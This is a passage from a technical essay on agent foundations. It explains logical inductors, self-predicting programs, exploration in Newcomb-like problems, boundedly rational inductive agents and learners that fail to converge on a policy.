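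Wyeth's mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero, even after reading its own source code. He leaves open what happens when learning drives the probability of an action very close to zero. He also tried to prove that the agent is nearly optimal if it is almost certain that it will keep following its own rule in the true environment. He now marks that theorem as broken because the agent may underestimate actions it doesn't take.

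In the island example, suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it is a program that will stay. When it considers jumping, it has to discard that hypothesis and rely on the remaining 0.1%, which may consist mostly of programs that sink.

| Agent | What is guaranteed about actions it almost never takes |
|---|---|
| Self-AIXI | nothing, unless its self-model is good enough after those actions |
| Embedded planner | it responds optimally to its beliefs about them, which may be false |
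| Approximate planner with the new oracle | the same, up to an error that shrinks over time |
| Wyeth's agent | its forecasts about them are defined, but may be false |

Experimenting would correct many of these beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents, but warns that random exploration can leave an agent permanently disabled. In Wyeth's setting, interference with the agent's actions can also correct the beliefs. If the interference always leaves every action at least some fixed chance of happening, the agent's estimates of the actions' values become accurate.

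But experiments can also destroy cooperation between twins. Suppose both intend to cooperate, but each independently defects by accident 1% of the time. Each twin learns that when it defects, the other still cooperates 99% of the time, so it expects $2.98 from defecting and $1.98 from cooperating. If it can't distinguish an accident from a choice, it starts to defect, and its twin does the same. This wouldn't happen if the accidents coincided, as they would for two copies that used the same list of random numbers.

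## What can a computable agent learn about a predictor that reasons about it?

The embedded planners of the previous section forecast themselves accurately, but they rely on oracles that no computer can supply. A logical inductor needs no oracle. It is an ordinary program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. However, these probabilities become good only in the long run, and no general method can determine how long that takes.

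Garrabrant and colleagues treat these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. On each day n, the reasoner posts its prices and must buy or sell shares at those prices. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. On day n, it might output everything Peano Arithmetic (PA) can prove in at most n characters.

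Traders are programs that try to profit from bad prices. Each trader takes as input all the prices up to and including today's and computes how much of each sentence to buy or sell. It must do this in a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n<sup>3</sup>, and the amounts must vary continuously with the prices.

Many sentences have no proof yet, so the definition uses the value of a trader's holdings in every world consistent with the published theorems. A world here assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, following the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the deductive process later publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even if nobody ever proves either sentence.

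A trader exploits a market if the trader's net worth, across all days and all the worlds not yet ruled out on each day, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

A market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail this test. A trader could buy one share a day and, once the theorem was proved, would gain 50 cents every day.

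### How the algorithm finds its prices

Today's prices have to take account of today's trades, which depend on those prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem resolves this circularity, as it did for public forecasts. Suppose a trader buys T(p) shares of a sentence when the price is p, where a negative number means selling. Consider a rule that moves the price from p to p + T(p), but never below 0 or above 1. This rule is continuous, so it leaves some price unchanged. At that price, the trader buys only if a share already costs $1 and sells only if it costs nothing, so the trader can't profit.

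For example, if one trader buys 3 × (0.9 − p) shares and another buys 0.5 − p, their combined demand is 3.2 − 4p. This is zero at 80 cents, where the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3.

The full algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into one:

1. List the traders, and let trader number k start on day k.
2. For each whole number b, make a copy of the trader that reduces its trades so that it can never lose more than $b. Scale this copy's trades by 2<sup>−k−b</sup>.
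3. Add up all the scaled trades. On day n, search for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars in any world.

The combined trader's gains never exceed $1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its scaled copies would gain without limit, while all the other copies together could lose at most $2. The combined trader would then gain without limit too, which contradicts the $1 bound. So the prices form a logical inductor.

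### Predicting programs without running them

Suppose a polynomial-time program can list provable sentences φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub> and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n tends to $1, however long the proofs are. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 99 cents, wait for the proof, and repeat, gaining at least a cent each time.

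This lets an agent forecast P without simulating it. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be "the predictor fills the box in game n", and suppose the agent always takes one box in time. Each φ<sub>n</sub> is then a theorem that takes little time to write down. The inductor's price for φ<sub>n</sub> on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the predictor runs for far longer than the inductor. The time inequality doesn't apply, because the inductor generalises from earlier games instead of running the current one.

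If a sequence has no pattern that an efficient program could find, the price approaches the overall frequency. The price of "the n-th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows, assuming remote digits are as unpredictable as they seem. The digit program of the first section could therefore learn its 90% probability of a full box from a logical inductor. The prices of "full" and "empty" also approach a total of $1 before either can be verified, since a trader could otherwise buy or sell both and keep the difference.

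### A sentence about its own price

Let χ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents", which arithmetic can express by the diagonal lemma. If the price is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and the price should have been high. Otherwise, the sentence is false and the price should have been low.

Suppose the price is above 81 cents on infinitely many days. The sentence is false on each of those days, so a trader can sell a share for at least 81 cents each time and never have to pay out. If the price is below 79 cents on infinitely many days, a trader can buy shares that later pay $1, gaining at least 21 cents each time. Neither can happen in a logical inductor, and the same argument works for any margin, however small. The price therefore tends to 80 cents. If the sentence's threshold is p rather than 80 cents, the price tends to p.

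The sentence is still either true or false on any particular day. The price might be 79.9999 cents one day and 80.0001 cents the next, and someone with enough time could calculate which. But no efficient trader can find a pattern to exploit, so the sentence looks true about 80% of the time to such traders. A reflective oracle handles the same paradox by answering at random, whereas the inductor's prices are deterministic. A stable price exists because every trader must change its trades gradually as the price changes. If a trader could buy at any price below 80 cents and sell at any other, no price would be stable.

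Apart from such borderline cases, the inductor learns to price sentences about its own beliefs accurately. If the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n is clearly between 60 and 70 cents, the price of the sentence stating this tends to $1. If it is clearly outside that range, the sentence's price tends to zero. The margin that counts as "clearly" can shrink towards zero as n grows.

The inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Its price for φ<sub>n</sub> today approaches the price it expects to give φ<sub>n</sub> on any chosen later day. Roughly, if it supposes that its later price will be above 95 cents, it prices φ<sub>n</sub> at no less than about 95 cents. A sensible exception is the sentence "my later price for this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the inductor supposes that the later price is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, and the inductor gives it a probability near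 zero. If it supposes that the later price is extremely close to 50 cents, it gives the sentence a probability of about one half.

By Löb's theorem, no consistent proof system that includes PA can prove that everything it proves is true. A logical inductor's confidence in its proof system comes from experience, so it is weaker than a proof. For any computable function f and large n, an inductor based on PA is nearly certain on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer characters. The probability it assigns to "PA is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, stays below 1 even in the limit.

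### Five programs that predict themselves

A program can use the probabilities an inductor assigns to sentences about the program's output. Scott Garrabrant has described several such programs. In the versions below, the program chooses "left" or "right" on day n, and Pr stands for the inductor's probabilities on that day.

```
Contrarian:  if Pr(left) < 1/2, output "left"
             otherwise, output "right"

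Biased:      if Pr(left) < p, output "left"
             otherwise, output "right"

Greedy:      if Pr(win | left) > Pr(win | right), output "left"
             otherwise, output "right"

Explorer:    if Pr(left) < ε, output "left"
             if Pr(right) < ε, output "right"
             otherwise, do what Greedy does

Imitator:    if Pr(left) < ε, output "left"
             if Pr(right) < ε, output "right"
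             otherwise, output "left" if Pr(left) < Pr(left | win), and "right" if not
```

Contrarian checks whether it is more likely to go right than left, and goes left if so. This has the same structure as the paradoxical sentence, so the probability of "left" tends to 1/2. Although the program uses no randomness, its choices look like coin tosses to any efficient observer. They can include very long runs of "left", and the proportion of "left" repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 but may not converge to it. Biased works the same way with a threshold of p, so its outputs look like tosses of a coin that lands "left" with probability p.

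The other three programs are designed to win. Suppose "left" always wins and "right" wins half the time. Greedy picks the choice with the higher estimated probability of winning, but it may still go right forever. Pr(win | left) is the price of a bet that returns the stake if the program doesn't go left. A wealthy trader could keep that price low by betting heavily that "left" never wins. Greedy would then avoid "left", so the stakes would always be returned and the trader would never lose its money. The same thing can happen in the five-and-ten problem.

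Explorer prevents this by going left whenever it is nearly certain that it won't do so. It therefore goes left at least about a fraction ε of the time, and bets on what happens when it does must be settled. The inductor learns that "left" always wins, so Explorer eventually goes left except for a fraction ε of the time.

Imitator asks what it probably did, supposing that it won, and tries to make its choices match that answer. If x is the probability of "left", Bayes' rule gives

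Pr(left | win) = x / (x + (1 − x)/2) = 2x / (1 + x).

The expression 2x/(1 + x) is greater than x for every x strictly between 0 and 1 (at x = 1/2 it is 2/3), so Imitator goes left every time the exploration rules don't apply, rather than moving towards "left" in small steps. Traders bet on this and push x up until it reaches 1 − ε, and Imitator ends up behaving like Explorer.

Exploration is harmful if one of the choices is disastrous, so it would be better to explore less and less over time. But shrinking ε doesn't work. Suppose ε is 1/n on day n, and consider only days 2, 4, 8, 16, …. A wealthy trader could keep the probability of "left" just above ε on those days by buying shares in "left" that turn out to be worthless. Each share would cost about 1/n dollars, so the trader would spend about 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1 in total for every share it bought per day. The program would then never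 explore on those days, and could choose wrongly on all of them. A more careful rule explores infinitely often on every easily described set of days, while the overall proportion of days with exploration still tends to zero.

### Slower, equal and faster predictors

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an agent like Explorer a version of Newcomb's problem. With the usual dollar amounts, the predictor puts q × $1,000,000 in the closed box, where q is the probability it assigns to the agent taking one box. The agent explores with ε = 1%, and otherwise takes the action its inductor expects to pay more.

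Suppose first that the predictor uses the same inductor, run to the same day. The agent then knows q, and q doesn't depend on whether the agent is about to explore, so in every round taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one would have. The agent learns this and takes both boxes 99% of the time. q therefore falls to about 1%, the closed box holds about $10,000, and the agent averages $10,990.

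A slower predictor, which stops its inductor on an earlier day, produces the same result. The agent can work out the forecast, and the forecast doesn't depend on which rounds turn out to be exploratory. This is a version of the agent-simulates-predictor problem in which the agent learns from experience. An agent can avoid it by choosing a policy early, as described above.

A much faster predictor can calculate the agent's exact choice, including when it will explore. The agent therefore gets $1,000,000 whenever it takes one box and $1,000 when it takes both, so it learns to take one.

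| Predictor | Forecast when the agent explores | Agent usually takes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | the usual one | both boxes | about $10,990 |
| Equally fast | the usual one | both boxes | about $10,990 |
| Faster | matches the actual choice | one box | $990,010 |

P from the running example counts as faster if N is large enough, because it runs the whole agent, including the inductor. But the agent's exploration has to come from its own deterministic calculation. If the agent explored using real coin tosses, which P can't foresee, it would learn to take both boxes.

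Exploration therefore gives the agent accurate beliefs about what happens when it explores. But the same action can have a different outcome when the agent chooses it for a reason the predictor could foresee. This is also why such an agent learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it, as did the twins whose accidental defections were independent.

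One difficulty remains even with a much faster predictor. Suppose the agent sees the result of a coin toss that the predictor doesn't know, and can then take or leave $1,000. If the coin landed tails, the agent also receives $1,000,000 if the predictor expects it to leave the $1,000 after heads. The best policy is to leave the $1,000 after heads and take it after tails, which averages $500,500. But after heads the agent can't win the million, and after tails its choice doesn't affect the forecast, so it learns to take the $1,000 in both cases and averages $1,000. An updateless agent would choose its policy using the probabilities it had before the toss. Nobody knew how to combine that method with a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from updating a fixed prior.

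### Agents that test promises

An alternative is to drop the question of what an untaken action would have paid. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, judge an agent only by the rewards it actually receives over a long series of decisions. In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

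- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It must have followed the hypothesis in some test rounds, and the total reward in those rounds must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

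The second condition forces the agent to keep testing attractive promises, and the first stops it from claiming high rewards that it doesn't get.

An auction produces such an agent. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but none can bid more money than it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i<sup>2</sup>) for hypothesis i in round n. Over all rounds, each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so it can always eventually afford another test. The allowances in round n total only about 1.64/n across all hypotheses, so their effect on the agent's average estimate disappears as n grows.

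If every hypothesis needs at most about g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t) multiplied by a function that may grow as slowly as we like. Except in trivial cases, g(t) steps alone aren't enough. The agent is therefore just outside its own class of hypotheses, as AIXI is, but this matters less here because the hypotheses are advice about what to do and don't have to describe the other players.

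Suppose a predictor always foresees the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem. The hypothesis "take one box and get $1,000,000" is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent estimates its reward to be at least $1,000,000. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, it must earn that much on average, so it takes one box in all but a vanishing share of rounds. More generally, if an efficient program can identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, the agent eventually averages at least that reward.

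Oesterheld and colleagues also apply the theory to an offer designed to defeat perfect reasoners. Option A pays 50 cents. Option B pays $1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses A, and otherwise pays nothing. The option a deterministic agent doesn't choose is always worth more, so no such agent can both know the value of each option and choose the better one. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take A and expect 50 cents. B would have paid $1 each time, so a standard that counted missed rewards would count a 50-cent loss in every round, even though no deterministic agent can earn more on this offer.

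### Games between such agents

When two of these agents play a game repeatedly, each tries only to maximise its reward in the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that they can still come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee with a single fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defecting guarantees $1 and mutual cooperation pays each player $3, so lasting cooperation is possible.

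Each agent has to keep testing the hypothesis "defect and get $4", since $4 is more than it gets by cooperating. Cooperation can survive without threats if both agents run this test in the same rounds. Each then gets only $1 for defecting, and the hypothesis fails. If they ran the test in different rounds, the defecting agent would get its $4 and would have to take the hypothesis seriously.

The theorem shows that suitable pairs of agents exist, but other pairs may settle on mutual defection. The only guarantee for every pair is that each player eventually averages at least what a fixed action could secure, which is $1 here.

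### Learners that never settle

As described above, a value-based reinforcement learner can't settle on one-boxing if the predictor foresees the probability of each choice but not which choice the learner will randomly make. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues show in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that this result depends on the learner never ceasing to explore. A learner that stops exploring could keep taking one box, because it would no longer find out that taking both pays more.

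Some problems prevent these learners from settling on a policy. In "Death in Damascus", a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who can foresee the traveller's probabilities, waits in one of the cities. If the traveller stays in Damascus 99% of the time, Death is there 99% of the time, so fleeing to Aleppo is much safer. A learner that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value will switch to Aleppo, find Death there, and switch back. The only stable policy is to choose each city half the time, which such a learner never does.

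Other learners vary their probabilities smoothly with their estimates, and could choose both cities equally often. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions on which these learners fail too. Choosing all three equally often is again the only stable policy, but the rewards push a learner near it further away. By Kakutani's theorem, a stable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the agent's probabilities. But trial and error may never reach it, as with the pollster whose errors doubled at every attempt.

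The boundedly rational inductive agent does better in Newcomb's problem partly because its auction uses no randomness, so a predictor with enough computing power can foresee the agent's tests as well as its ordinary choices. Infra-Bayesian agents compare whole policies instead of learning a separate value for each action. Aryal and colleagues have implemented a small infra-Bayesian agent for Newcomb-like problems.

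### How long does the learning take?

Logical inductors are far too slow to use. The published algorithm finds each day's prices by trying one list of fractions after another, and it checks each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences that the traders trade. With 100 unrelated sentences, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. The algorithm also has no way to concentrate its computation on a question that matters for a decision, such as whether today's box is full.

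A faster computer would not remove the uncertainty about when the prices become reliable. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Look for a margin and a day, later than the calculated one, on which the price of φ is still further than that margin from $1.

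If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the price tends to a limit below $1, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in a system as strong as PA, so no program can calculate those days for every φ. Particular sequences of sentences might still have useful bounds. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task as a way to improve the theory. In September 2026, Levine still presented logical induction as one way for a program to have graded confidence about another program before it finds a proof.

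The guarantees also don't constrain what happens on any single day. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it still meets the criterion, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one day of bad prices. The same is true if the prices are bad for the first million days. Boundedly rational inductive agents have the same weakness, since both of their conditions concern only the long run. An agent that meets P once, on day 23, could therefore satisfy either theory and still be certain that a full box is empty.
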